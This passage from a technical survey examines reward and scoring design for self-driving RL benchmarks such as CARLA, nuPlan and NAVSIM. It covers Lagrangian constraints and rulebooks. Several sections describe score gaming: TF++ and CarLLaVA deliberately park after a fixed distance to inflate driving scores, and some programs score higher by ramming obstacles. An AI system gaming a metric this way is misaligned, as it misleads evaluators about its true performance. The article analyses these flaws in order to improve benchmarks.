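Like CARLA's original reward, this one fails Knox and colleagues' parked-car test, because a car that crashes halfway keeps 49 points and a parked car gets zero.

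Ending the run can even benefit the car if the rewards are negative. Under Roach's formula, a car that drives at the right speed but is three metres off centre gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 per step. If it can't get back to its lane, it does better by straying further, because the run then ends with a single penalty of one point. CaRL avoids this because no reward is negative until the run ends.

nuPlan needed a different arrangement, because its scenes last 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route early. A car that had finished would have nothing left to lose, and Jaeger and colleagues found that their planners drove aggressively to make quick progress. They therefore gave 40% weight to the usual reward and added a survival bonus of 0.4 points per step, which comes to 60 points over the 150 steps.

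With this bonus, a car that stands still throughout earns 60 points, and one that crashes halfway through the scene and the route earns about 50. The parked car now scores higher, as it should. But the scoring is still very lenient, because driving earns as much on average as standing still even if the car crashes in about four scenes out of five.

### Small and large batches

Jaeger and colleagues tested both rewards on 36 CARLA routes of one to two kilometres. The programs did not use cameras. They received an exact map-like view of the road and everyone on it. The comparison varied the mini-batch size, which is the number of recorded steps that the learner averages over for each update. These are the average driving scores from five training runs, with the standard deviation between runs:

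| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the large batch and Roach's reward, the car often didn't drive at all. While standing still, it stayed in position and pointed the right way, so it lost only the speed reward. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger batches average out the random variation that might otherwise move the learner out of such a local optimum.

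The result is good evidence that dense hints can trap a learner, but it doesn't show that a simple reward is always better. With the usual small batch, CaRL's reward scored 13 points lower than Roach's, so someone who compared them only at that setting would reasonably have kept the hints.

The experiment also does not show whether the car was permanently stuck or just learning slowly. For the same amount of driving, a batch four times as large allows a quarter as many updates. At the end of training, the car with Roach's reward had begun to accelerate but had not yet learned to steer, so longer training might have helped.

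Large batches matter because they let many simulators collect driving data at once. Jaeger and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 300 million steps and the batch size to 16,384, and the driving score rose from 31 to 64. The starting score was lower than the earlier 38 because they had since changed the program, most importantly by giving it a wider view of the road, which lowered its score at first.

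They do not report a run with Roach's reward at 300 million steps, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the extra data. On the same routes, Roach scored 22 with its original settings, and a program that imitated a rule-based driver scored 62. The rule-based driver scored 73, but it had inside information about the test situations.

Added rewards can also work when the learner can't get trapped in a poor strategy such as standing still. For nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues trained another version of CaRL that earned separate points for progress, safe gaps, keeping to the speed limit and comfort, in the same proportions as nuPlan's score. Trained on twice as much data as the original CaRL, it scored 93.1 in reactive traffic, compared with the original's 90.6. In early CARLA tests, the same kind of reward made cars stand still. They explain that this doesn't happen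 in nuPlan because its scenes start with the car already moving at the human driver's speed, so it has to drive from the beginning.

### Results from 2026

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) compared a simple and a complex reward over 100 billion steps of self-play training, in which one policy controls all the cars in a scene. The simple reward covered only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road, while the complex one also covered things like comfort and lane alignment.

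Cars trained with either reward rarely caused collisions when driving among copies of themselves. In traffic controlled by a standard rule-based model, cars trained with the simple reward had a collision rate about ten times as high, and it did not steadily improve with training. The gap was even larger with the complex reward. The cars therefore still learned to drive with the extra terms, but neither reward prepared them for drivers they had not met in training.

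The simple reward also left out things that passengers would notice. In nuPlan's reactive traffic, a car trained with it scored 39 for comfort and 67 overall, while CaRL scored 89 for comfort and 91 overall on the same scenes. Distelzweig and colleagues trained their car in a different simulator, so the reward may not explain the whole gap, but CaRL's soft penalties for rough driving and near-collisions probably explain some of it.

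Some recent papers still use sums of hints as rewards. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a speed bonus and a lane-centre penalty to its reward for progress. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) deducts 500 points for a collision and up to 22.5 points per step for being off the planned path. A car that drives 1.5 metres off the path for 23 steps therefore loses more points than it would for a collision, although a collision also ends the run. The path penalty discourages the car from moving over to give a badly parked van more room.

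*MILER* builds on CaRL's training code and adapts the schedule of rising penalties that Knox and colleagues proposed. The penalties for collisions, unsafe speeds and rough driving rise steadily over the first 2% of training. Because the schedule depends on the amount of training, not the car's skill, the penalties reach full size even if the car still crashes often.

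## Limits and priority orders in place of weights

Most of the scores so far deduct points for each violation, so a car can make up for a violation by scoring well elsewhere. Designers have two main alternatives. They can limit how often a violation may happen and let the training process set the size of the penalty, or they can rank the rules so that a gain on a lower-ranked rule never makes up for a loss on a higher-ranked one.

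### Setting a rate

An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two policies. One has a return of 90 and a cost of 12, where cost is a separate total that measures violations. The other has a return of 70 and a cost of 5. If the limit on cost is 8, only the second policy meets it. A fixed penalty can also rank the second policy higher, but only if the penalty is large enough. At 2 points per unit of cost, the first policy scores 66 and the second 60, while at 3 points the first scores 54 and the second 55.

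OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which introduces a set of simulated robot tasks, explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate instead of setting the fine in advance, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

The formal version is a constrained Markov decision process:

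$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here π is the policy, J_R is its average return, J_C is its average number of violations (for instance, per 1,000 km), and d is the budget. Each type of violation can have its own budget.

Standard learning methods maximise a single number, so the usual approach combines the return and the limit into one expression, the Lagrangian:

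$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

The number λ (lambda) is the Lagrange multiplier, and it can't be negative. At any given moment the learner just sees an ordinary reward with a deduction of λ points per violation. What differs from a fixed penalty is that λ changes during training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

The step size η (eta) scales each change in the penalty. When the car is over budget, the bracket is positive and the penalty rises; when it is under budget, the penalty falls. The penalty never drops below zero, because a negative penalty would reward violations.

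Suppose the budget is 2 violations per 1,000 km, η is 3 and the penalty starts at 8 points. Suppose also that a car trained with penalty λ commits 10 − λ/2 violations per 1,000 km. The first four updates are:

| Penalty | Violations per 1,000 km | Over or under budget | New penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | +4 | 8 + 12 = 20 |
| 20 | 0 | −2 | 20 − 6 = 14 |
| 14 | 3 | +1 | 14 + 3 = 17 |
| 17 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 17 − 1.5 = 15.5 |

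The penalty is closing in on 16, where the car commits exactly 2 violations per 1,000 km.

A designer who had guessed 16 at the start would have ended up with the same car. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that in theory a fixed penalty of the right size solves the same problem as the limit. That size is hard to find. Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can convert a desired level of safety into a penalty before training. The indifference point doesn't provide that conversion either, because the trained car's crash rate also depends on the roads and on how well it learns to drive.

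The final penalty of 16 points also means that loosening the limit slightly would gain the car about 16 points for each extra violation allowed. A designer who thinks a violation is much worse than that has a reason to tighten the limit.

### Searching for penalties by hand

In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) measured how hard it can be to find suitable fixed penalties. Their agent had to reach a goal in a small arena like those in video games, while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy 99% of the time. They tried seven sizes for each penalty, in every combination.

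With only the marker rule, every penalty size made the agent obey it, and many also let the agent do the main task well. With the marker and lava rules, only 2 of 49 combinations of penalty sizes produced an agent that obeyed both rules and did the task well. With all three rules, none of the 343 combinations produced such an agent. A finer search might have found some, but testing each combination takes a full training run.

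Roy and colleagues then used limits on how often the agent could break each rule. At each step, a counter records 1 if the agent breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, so the average is the share of time spent breaking it. The designer can then limit contact with lava to, for example, 1% of the time.

This worked for each rule separately. With five rules at once, the agent obeyed all of them but, like a parked car, failed to reach its goal. Roy and colleagues fixed this by adding a limit that required the agent to reach its goal in 99% of runs.

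### A comparison on NAVSIM

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) compares limits against fixed weights for driving. The researchers started with a vision-language model that had learned to imitate human drivers and trained it further on about 11,000 NAVSIM scenes. In each scene the model proposed 16 plans, and the learning algorithm compared each plan with the group's average.

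The version with limits maximised the averaged part of EPDMS, which includes progress. At least 99% of plans had to avoid at-fault collisions, at least 99% had to stay on the road and at least 99% had to drive in the right direction. Other versions used a weighted sum of the same four parts, either with equal weights or with weights tuned to the starting model's behaviour, with 80% of the tuned weight on staying on the road. Another version used EPDMS itself as the reward.

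The test had 450 difficult real scenes and 5,462 synthetic ones. All figures are out of 100, and the first three columns are for the real scenes:

| Training signal | No at-fault collision | On the road | Progress | EPDMS, real | EPDMS, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 95.3 | 78.9 | 83.6 | 65.1 | 44.4 |
| Equal weights | 90.8 | 66.1 | 95.4 | 49.0 | 37.0 |
| Tuned weights | 93.2 | 76.5 | 89.0 | 62.3 | 38.5 |
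| EPDMS as reward | 89.7 | 80.0 | 94.4 | 61.2 | 38.1 |
| Limits | 95.7 | 92.8 | 79.6 | 77.4 | 51.6 |

With limits, the car left the road in about 7% of real scenes, down from 21% before this training, and its progress fell by four points. With the fixed weights, the car made more progress than before training but left the road slightly more often, even when staying on the road had 80% of the weight.

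Training on EPDMS lowered the EPDMS score. Girgis and colleagues attribute the drop to the gates, because when a gate sets the reward to zero, improvements in the rest of the plan don't change it.

When part of the comparison was repeated using PPO, the agent trained with limits scored 73.7 on real scenes and 53.6 on synthetic ones, against 58.9 and 41.5 for the agent trained with EPDMS as the reward. The advantage therefore doesn't depend on one learning method.

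The order of the arithmetic also mattered. The learner divides scores by their spread within the group of 16 plans. If it adds up the weighted parts first, a part that varies more gets more influence. When one plan in 16 leaves the road, the spread of that part is 0.24, and when eight do, it is 0.5, so the same penalty counts about twice as much relative to progress. Girgis and colleagues instead divided each part by its own spread before applying the weights. This raised the score of the version with limits from 74.3 to 77.4 on real scenes and from 43.6 to 51.6 on synthetic ones. (The table shows this better variant for limits and for both sets of weights.)

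This is good evidence that limits beat a reasonable first guess at the weights, but Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets of weights. Spoor and colleagues made a harder comparison on eight simulated robot tasks, with 2,480 training runs in total. They tried 25 fixed penalties on each task and compared the best one for a given limit with two methods that adjust the penalty automatically. No method was consistently best. Limits probably help mainly by removing the need to search for a good penalty, rather than by producing a better driver than the best fixed penalty would.

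The car also missed its 99% targets in the test. On synthetic scenes, it avoided at-fault collisions only 85.3% of the time and stayed on the road 83.0% of the time. It had met the road target during training, but training enforces a limit only on the scenes it includes.

Sometimes the policy exceeds the limit by a wide margin even on a familiar task. In *CRLLK*, Gao, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained small robot cars to keep to their lane with a limit of 0.02 collisions per run. In simulation, one version averaged 0.05 and another 0.17. The same learners with a fixed reward did much worse, averaging 0.34 and 0.38.

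### Problems with limits

A limit on the average violation rate permits a few terrible runs. Over 1,000 drives of 10 km, a limit of 2 violations per 1,000 km allows 20 violations, and a car that commits all 20 on one drive still meets it. Ray and colleagues list stricter kinds of limit. One caps the probability of a bad run, and another caps the average over the worst runs. The car's worst 1% of drives are ten drives that average 2 violations each. A cap of 1 on that average would reject this car but accept one that committed one violation on each of 20 drives.

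Designers can also let the penalty depend on the situation, so that it is higher at a busy junction than on an empty road. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes one such method, which replaces the single λ with a function λ(s) of the current state.

Learners also tend to commit as many violations as the limit allows. In a simple grid world where Girgis and colleagues allowed a 1% rate of stepping on lava, the agent's rate rose towards 1% because shortcuts across it helped the agent reach its goal. Ray and colleagues consider limits natural for safety because, past some point, a system is safe enough. That argument is reasonable for drifting out of the lane centre but much less convincing for hitting pedestrians, where a designer would probably want a deduction for every collision as well as a limit.

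When Roy and colleagues tested an impossible limit by forbidding an agent ever to touch the ground, the penalty kept growing until learning collapsed. They solved this by making all the weights add up to 1, so that no penalty could grow without bound. But an impossible limit can then take nearly all the weight, and Girgis and colleagues warn that progress on the other limits may stall. A budget of zero violations is also risky, because the number of violations can't fall below zero, so the penalty can rise but never fall.

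The number of violations can also swing above and below the budget during training. In the example with a budget of 2, changing η from 3 to 4 is enough to cause this. A penalty of 14 gives 3 violations, which raises the penalty to 18. That gives 1 violation, which lowers the penalty back to 14, and the cycle repeats forever. The car averages exactly 2 violations but is over budget half the time.

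*Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) reports such swings in simulated lane changes, overtaking and intersections, and attributes them to a rapidly growing multiplier. The comparison used a single random seed and was made to test a rival method, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* proposes a remedy from control engineering. The usual update reacts to the violations that have built up over time. The new version also reacts to the current excess and to how fast violations are increasing, which dampens the swings. It doesn't work reliably. On one of Spoor and colleagues' navigation tasks, with a limit of 10, it ended with an average cost of 27, compared with 9 for the usual update, though it did better on some other tasks.

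All of these updates handle very rare violations poorly, so limits work best for violations that happen often enough to measure. If the budget is one crash per million kilometres and each update uses 1,000 km of driving, almost every update records no crashes and lowers the penalty a little. A single crash then raises it by about a thousand times as much.

Critics also object that limits don't solve the problem, because somebody still has to define each violation correctly. Ray and colleagues accept that the definitions can be wrong, but argue that keeping them separate from the task helps. A rule against striking people applies to a robot whatever it is building, while a reward for assembling one product may be useless for another.

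### Ranking the rules

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method used at the self-driving company nuTonomy. A rulebook is a list of rules with an order of priority. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it, with zero for full compliance. A rule against harming people, for instance, could measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

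An outcome x is at least as good as an outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranked rule less than y does. When the rules form a single ranked list, this is a lexicographic order, like the order of words in a dictionary. The planner compares outcomes on the top rule first and moves to the next rule only if they tie.

In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car can't stop in time for an obstacle but can avoid it by crossing a double solid line. Suppose the obstacle is a fallen cyclist and the oncoming lane is empty. The car can either brake in its lane and hit the cyclist at 15 km/h, or swerve and drive 12 metres over the line.

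A weighted sum needs a price for each. If hitting the cyclist costs 50 points and driving over the line costs 5 points per metre, the scores are:

| | Brake in lane | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the cyclist | 50 | 0 |
| Driving over the line | 0 | 60 |
| Total deduction | 50 | 60 |

Under the weighted sum, hitting the cyclist scores better than crossing the line. If the detour were only 8 metres, crossing would score better. Under a rulebook that ranks harm to people above lane markings, crossing is always the better choice, however long the detour. NAVSIM's gates apply a crude version of this order within a single scene.

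Large weights can sometimes reproduce the ranking. If a detour can never exceed 100 metres, any deduction above 500 points for hitting the cyclist leads to the same choice as the rulebook. But each higher level needs a deduction larger than the combined total of all those below it, so the deductions grow quickly.

A rulebook can still rank the options when all of them break the top rule, and the planner picks the one that breaks it least. This avoids the runaway penalties that a limit can cause when it can't be met.

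Someone still has to rank the rules. nuTonomy's production code had about 15, and Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They think public regulation, rather than engineers, should determine the priorities that concern safety and liability. A rulebook can leave some of the other rules unranked for the manufacturer to rank.

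Data can also help set the priority order. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, sorts its rules into groups and starts with a default ranking. An algorithm then swaps priorities between groups to match people's choices between recorded drives.

### When the top rule decides everything

A strict order lets even a slight gain on a higher rule outweigh any loss on the lower ones. Censi and colleagues ran an experiment in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at only 3.5 m/s², so it needed almost 13 metres to stop. When the planner treated all collisions alike, it swerved into the oncoming lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above collisions caused by others, it stayed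 in its lane and accepted the faster impact. It would have made the same choice however small the reduction in blame and however much more severe the collision caused by others.

The same thing happens with risk. A planner usually has only estimates of each option's collision risk, and these are almost never exactly equal. If the top rule is to minimise the probability of a collision, a plan with a risk of 1.0 in a billion beats one with 1.1 in a billion, even if it takes an hour longer. Lower rules apply only in a tie, so they would almost never affect the choice, and staying parked would usually rank first.

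The natural reply is to ignore small differences, but this has to be done carefully. Suppose the planner treats two risks as equal if they differ by less than 1 in a million, and then prefers the faster plan:

| Plan | Risk per million trips | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Slow |
| B | 0.6 | Medium |
| C | 1.2 | Fast |

B beats A on speed and C beats B on speed, but A beats C on safety, so there is no best plan. A fixed cutoff avoids this circle. If every risk below 1 in a million counts as zero, A and B tie on safety, C fails, and B wins on speed. Surmann and colleagues cite work by Li and Czarnecki that applied a priority order with thresholds to urban driving. The cutoff is effectively a limit, so the designer again has to choose a number.

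Strict orders are also slow to compute, because the planner has to solve for the top rule, fix the result, solve for the next rule, and so on. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, judged this too slow for a car that replans ten times a second. Their planner sorts the rules into four tiers (safety, traffic law, comfort and efficiency), gives the tiers weights that differ by orders of magnitude, and solves for all the rules at once, typically in 28 milliseconds.

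They state that this favours the higher tiers but does not guarantee their priority. A large enough benefit on a lower tier can still outweigh a violation on a higher one. The penalties are also squared, so small violations add almost nothing to the total. With a weight of 10,000 on safety and 1 on comfort, exceeding a safety margin by 0.005 units adds 0.25 points, while exceeding a comfort limit by a whole unit adds 1 point, so the planner would exceed the safety margin to stay within the comfort limit.

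Hajieghrary and colleagues tested the planner on 150 recorded traffic scenarios. Across 16 safety and traffic rules, its average compliance was within 0.04 percentage points of the human drivers'. But its compliance was 2.3 points lower than theirs for the speed limit and 2.1 points lower for staying on the drivable surface. These gaps occurred mostly in the scenarios where its path differed most from the human's.

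## Scoring well by stopping early or by driving through an obstacle

CARLA's driving score multiplies route completion by a penalty factor, so driving further raises the score only if the extra distance outweighs the penalties for any further violations. On the long routes of Leaderboard 2.0, even the best cars committed so many violations that they scored higher by parking after a kilometre or two. On a short route with an obstacle, the same formula can give a higher score to a car that hits the obstacle and keeps going than to one that stops.

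### The best place to stop

TransFuser++ (TF++) is a driving program that learned by imitating a rule-based driver. For the 2024 CARLA challenge, its developers worked out where it should stop to get the highest score. They assumed that violations build up evenly along the route. Suppose violations multiply the score by a factor I in each kilometre, the route is L kilometres long, and the car drives a share x of it. The expected score is then about

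$$DS(x) = 100\,x\,I^{Lx}$$

The 100x grows steadily with distance, while the other part shrinks by the same percentage every kilometre. The logarithm of the score is ln 100 + ln x + Lx ln I. Its slope, 1/x + L ln I, is zero at

$$x^* = -\frac{1}{L \ln I}$$

The official test routes averaged 10.295 km. The developers estimated I at 0.43 from tests on other routes, which is equivalent to about 1.65 vehicle collisions per kilometre and no other violations. Since ln 0.43 is −0.844, the expected score is highest when the car drives 1/(10.295 × 0.844), or 11.5%, of the route. A car that stops there, after 1.18 km, should score about 4.2 points, compared with 0.02 if it drives the whole route.

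The best stopping distance in kilometres is −1/ln I, so a car with this violation rate scores highest by stopping after 1.18 km, whether the route is 5 km or 50 km long. The penalty factor there is always 1/e, or about 0.37. On the official routes, driving to the end is the best choice only if I is at least 0.907, which is equivalent to at most roughly one vehicle collision every 5 km.

This calculation doesn't account for chance. If collisions happen at random, some runs have few of them and raise the average score. For a car whose only violations are vehicle collisions at the same average rate, this moves the best stopping point from 1.18 km to about 1.5 km. The developers also chose 1.5 km, but they did so because early results suggested that the secret test routes had fewer difficult situations per kilometre than the routes used for their estimate.

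### Two teams that stopped on purpose

TF++ used its speed sensor to track how far it had driven. After 1.5 km it set its target speed to zero and waited for the simulator to end the run. An agent that stops in the first quarter of a route gets no deduction, not even for slow driving.

The developers measured the effect on CARLA's 20 public validation routes, which average 12.4 km:

| TF++ | Route completion | Penalty factor | Driving score |
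|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps driving | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Stops early | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |

Stopping early raised the score more than fivefold, although the software drove no better.

The winner of the challenge's sensor track used the same trick. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CarLLaVA*, describe a driving program that uses only cameras and builds on a vision-language model. Once it had covered a set distance, it waited until its steering was nearly straight before stopping, because other vehicles might crash into a car parked in the middle of a junction. These are its official scores with different stopping distances:

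| Stopping distance | Driving score |
|---|---|
| 1.3 km | 3.93 |
| 1.8 km | 4.49 |
| 2.1 km | 6.87 |
| 2.4 km | 6.35 |

TF++ scored 5.18 in the same track, so CarLLaVA's scores at 1.3 and 1.8 km would not have won. Some of the variation is luck, though. Renz and colleagues submitted the 2.1 km version three times, and it scored 5.5, 6.8 and 5.3. Its average of 5.87 was almost the same as the 5.8 for the 2.4 km version.

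No entry in their results table completed more than 18.1% of the route on average. The developers of TF++ concluded that all the good entries must have stopped early, whether explicitly or implicitly. But low completion alone doesn't show that a team planned to stop early, because cars also get stuck. Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* that many blocked cars and scenario timeouts result directly from an earlier collision.

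### The repair of March 2025

CARLA's organisers wrote that participants had discovered the advantage of stopping and were looking for the best moment to stop instead of trying to complete the route. They said this went "against the spirit of the leaderboard", and in Leaderboard 2.1 they replaced the product of penalty factors with the reciprocal formula.

If violations again build up evenly, the new score and its slope are

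$$DS(x) = \frac{100\,x}{1 + kx}, \qquad \frac{d\,DS}{dx} = \frac{100}{(1+kx)^2}$$

Here k is the sum of the penalty coefficients that the car would collect over the whole route. The slope is always positive, so at a constant violation rate, driving further raises the car's score.

A car that hits 1.65 vehicles per kilometre has about 17 collisions on a 10.3 km route. Each has a coefficient of 0.7, so k is 11.9. Its expected scores under the two formulas are:

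| Share of route driven | Product (2.0) | Reciprocal (2.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 25% | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 7.2 |
| 100% | 0.02 | 7.7 |

The new formula removes the incentive to stop, but finishing the route adds little to the score. The car gains about half a point by driving the second half and hits eight or nine more vehicles along the way. On a real street, it would be much better for the car to stop halfway.

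### Gaming or prudence

The proof holds only if the violation rate is constant, but real routes have easy and hard stretches. Suppose a car drives the first half of a route without violations but would hit three vehicles in the second half. It scores 50 if it stops halfway and 100/(1 + 2.1), or 32, if it finishes.

Stopping can also pay near the end. Suppose a car has driven 90% of its route without a violation, and there is a probability q that it will hit a pedestrian on the rest. If it stops, it keeps 90 points. If it continues, it completes the route with 100 points or, after a collision, 50. Stopping is better when

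$$90 > 100\,(1-q) + 50\,q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q > 0.2$$

The March 2025 change kept this threshold at 20% for a car with no earlier violations, because hitting one pedestrian halves its score under both formulas. The old formula set the same threshold for every car, but the new one raises it for cars that have already committed violations. A car that has run five red lights gets 30 points if it stops at 90% of the route, 33.3 if it finishes without another violation and 25 if it hits a pedestrian, so it gains from stopping only if the risk of hitting the pedestrian is above 40%. A car with a bad record therefore has less reason to stop for a pedestrian than it did under the old formula.

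A careful human would stop at a far lower risk than 20%, so it would be odd to call it cheating when a car stops in that situation. Whether a stop games the score depends on the reason for it. TF++ was gaming the score, because its rule depended only on distance. It would have parked after 1.5 km on an empty road and driven into a dangerous junction at 1.4 km. A car that stops because it has detected a danger ahead is being prudent, even if the stop also raises its score. Testers can't tell the two apart from the score, but they can remove the danger and check whether the car still stops.

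The distance rule can't be defended on the grounds that a car that hits something every 600 metres shouldn't be on the road at all. That argument would mean the car should never set off, which would earn it zero points. Instead, it scores best by stopping at 1.18 km, by which point it has already hit about two vehicles on average.

### Shorter routes

Another solution is to shorten the routes. According to *ETA* (2025), driving scores on Leaderboard 2.0's long routes differed too little to compare methods well, which is why Bench2Drive uses short ones.

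The same driving can score far lower on long routes than on short ones. The long validation routes contain 93 difficult situations on average. Suppose a car completes every route and hits one vehicle in 20% of these situations. It then has about 19 collisions per route, and the product formula gives it a score of 100 × 0.6¹⁹, or 0.006. If each situation has its own route, the same car gets 100 points on 80% of the routes and 60 on the rest, for an average of 92.

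Stopping at a fixed distance, which worked on 10 km routes, is almost useless on Bench2Drive because its routes are about 150 metres long. It would help only a car that hits about two vehicles on every route.

Some benchmarks use routes of intermediate length. *BLUE* (2026) describes Longest6 v2, which has 36 routes of 1 to 2 km. It still multiplies the penalties, and a car has more chance to accumulate them on a longer route. On a 1.5 km route, stopping early raises the score only for a car that hits more than about 1.3 vehicles per kilometre.

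### A score based on violations per kilometre

The developers of TF++ proposed changing the formula instead. Their normalised driving score multiplies route completion by the average penalty factor per kilometre, I, instead of the factor for the whole drive:

$$NDS(x) = 100\,x\,I$$

If the violation rate is constant, I stays the same however far the car drives, so the score grows in proportion to distance. On the validation routes, TF++ gets a normalised score of 4.94 if it keeps driving and 2.27 if it stops early, whereas the ordinary score is higher if it stops early.

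Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) adopted this score for the validation routes in *PlanT 2.0* and kept the ordinary one for shorter routes. Their planner, which receives the exact positions of nearby objects instead of camera images, scored 28.6, while the rule-based driver it learned from scored 61.55. Both completed slightly more than 90% of the route, so violations account for almost all of the gap. Under the ordinary score, a few extra violations on a 12 km route could have pushed the planner's score close to zero.

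The drawback is that a violation lowers the normalised score less on a longer route. Suppose a car hits one pedestrian on a 10 km route and commits no other violations. With CARLA's original factor of 0.5, its average factor per kilometre is 0.5 to the power of 1/10, or 0.93, so it scores 93 if it finishes. If it instead drives 90% of the route without a violation and then stops to avoid the pedestrian, it scores 90. The car therefore scores higher by driving on, even when the collision is certain.

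The published scores use harsher penalties. To keep the results in the same range as before, the developers multiplied every penalty factor by 0.2, so hitting a pedestrian has a factor of 0.1 and running a red light has 0.14. In the same example, the car that hits the pedestrian now scores 79, and stopping gives a higher score on average if the risk of a collision is above about 49%.

But this adjustment also makes the penalties for different violations nearly equal. On a 10 km route, running one red light leaves a score of 82, and hitting a pedestrian leaves 79. Hitting a pedestrian reduced the score about as much as running two red lights under the original factors, but only about as much as running 1.2 under the adjusted ones. Raising every factor to the same power would have lowered the scores without changing these proportions.

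### Pushing between parked cars

On short routes, the incentive is reversed. Under Bench2Drive's product formula, a car that stops at an obstacle 40% of the way along the route scores 40, while a car that pushes past it, hits one vehicle and finishes scores 60.

Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, tested this in CARLA with two cars parked on opposite sides of the road. They narrowed the gap between them in 12 steps, from 3.64 metres until it was completely closed. The car under test is 1.84 metres wide. Allowing for mirrors and a safety margin, Bulat and colleagues treated any gap below 2.30 metres as blocked, which made four of the 12 widths impassable. They ran each of seven driving programs three times at every width, so each had 12 runs at blocked widths:

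| Driving program | Runs that stopped | Runs with contact | Average score, blocked | Average score, passable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 0 | 12 | 52.2 | 75.5 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 3 | 6 | 44.0 | 86.7 |
| TF++ | 12 | 0 | 40.6 | 78.1 |
| HiP-AD | 11 | 1 | 39.2 | 87.7 |
| TFv6 | 12 | 0 | 39.1 | 76.9 |
| Rule-based driver | 12 | 0 | 37.8 | 69.9 |
| BridgeDrive | 0 | 12 | 36.1 | 76.0 |

(In its other three runs, PlanT 2.0 got through a 2.07-metre gap without contact.)

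SimLingo never stopped at a blocked gap, yet it scored highest there. The three programs that stopped every time averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. BridgeDrive also never stopped, but it had the lowest score of all. It pushed one parked car as far as 55 metres.

The number of collisions may explain the difference between SimLingo and BridgeDrive. Each vehicle hit multiplies the score by 0.6, so a car that finishes after one collision scores 60. After two collisions it scores 36, slightly less than the cars that stopped. BridgeDrive's results also varied. In one run with the gap fully closed, it pushed through and scored 54.5, while TFv6 stopped in the same situation and scored 39.1.

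The change to CARLA's current formula discourages early stopping, but it would also make pushing through more attractive because it weakens the penalty for collisions. Two vehicle collisions on a completed route leave 42 points instead of 36, so a car could hit both parked cars and still outscore one that stops 40% of the way along.

Twelve runs per program is a small sample, because CARLA's results vary even with identical settings. When Bulat and colleagues repeated one test five times, they got two different scores, 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the simulated physics diverged. The twelve runs per program are good evidence that driving through an obstacle can raise the score, but the exact averages could easily change with more runs.

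Bench2Drive's success rate removes this incentive, but a car that correctly stops at a blocked road also fails, because it doesn't complete the route. If the run ended at the first collision, the car that hits the obstacle in the example above would score only 24 points, and the one that stops would score 40. But a single scrape would then end the test of a long route.

### The decision to try and the ability to pass

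A car can score low at a narrow gap because it did not enter or because it hit something. Bulat and colleagues separate these cases by measuring commitment, the probability that the car attempts the passage, and competence, the probability that it gets through without contact. For each program, they estimate the gap width at which each probability crosses one half.

| Driving program | Usually attempts from | Usually passes cleanly from |
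|---|---|---|
| Rule-based driver | 3.14 m | 3.14 m |
| TFv6 | 2.82 m | 2.84 m |
| TF++ | 2.67 m | 2.79 m |
| BridgeDrive | Every width | 2.90 m |
| SimLingo | Every width | 3.38 m |

TFv6's caution roughly matches its ability, since the two widths differ by only 2 cm. SimLingo needs the widest gap to pass cleanly but attempts every gap. A developer would probably need to teach SimLingo both when to stop and how to steer through a gap, while the rule-based driver mainly needs to become less cautious.

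These boundaries depend on the obstacle. In another test, a vending machine and two street barriers narrowed the road, but every width was passable. SimLingo passed cleanly through a gap of 2.44 metres, the narrowest any program managed. In 15 of the 42 clean passes by TFv6, TF++ and BridgeDrive, the car came within 13 cm of a barrier, less than the allowance for a mirror. Those runs still scored between 86 and 97.

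The driving score can favour a collision even when there is room to pass. In a third test, a vending machine stuck out into the lane but always left at least 2.32 metres for the car to get by. The rule-based driver hit the machine in all 36 runs and averaged 63.5 points. TF++ passed cleanly eight times, refused to pass 25 times and hit the machine three times, for an average of 50.8. Refusing was a mistake, but most people would probably prefer a needless stop to a collision.

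### Credit for a correct stop

To reward the right choice, Bulat and colleagues calculate decision accuracy:

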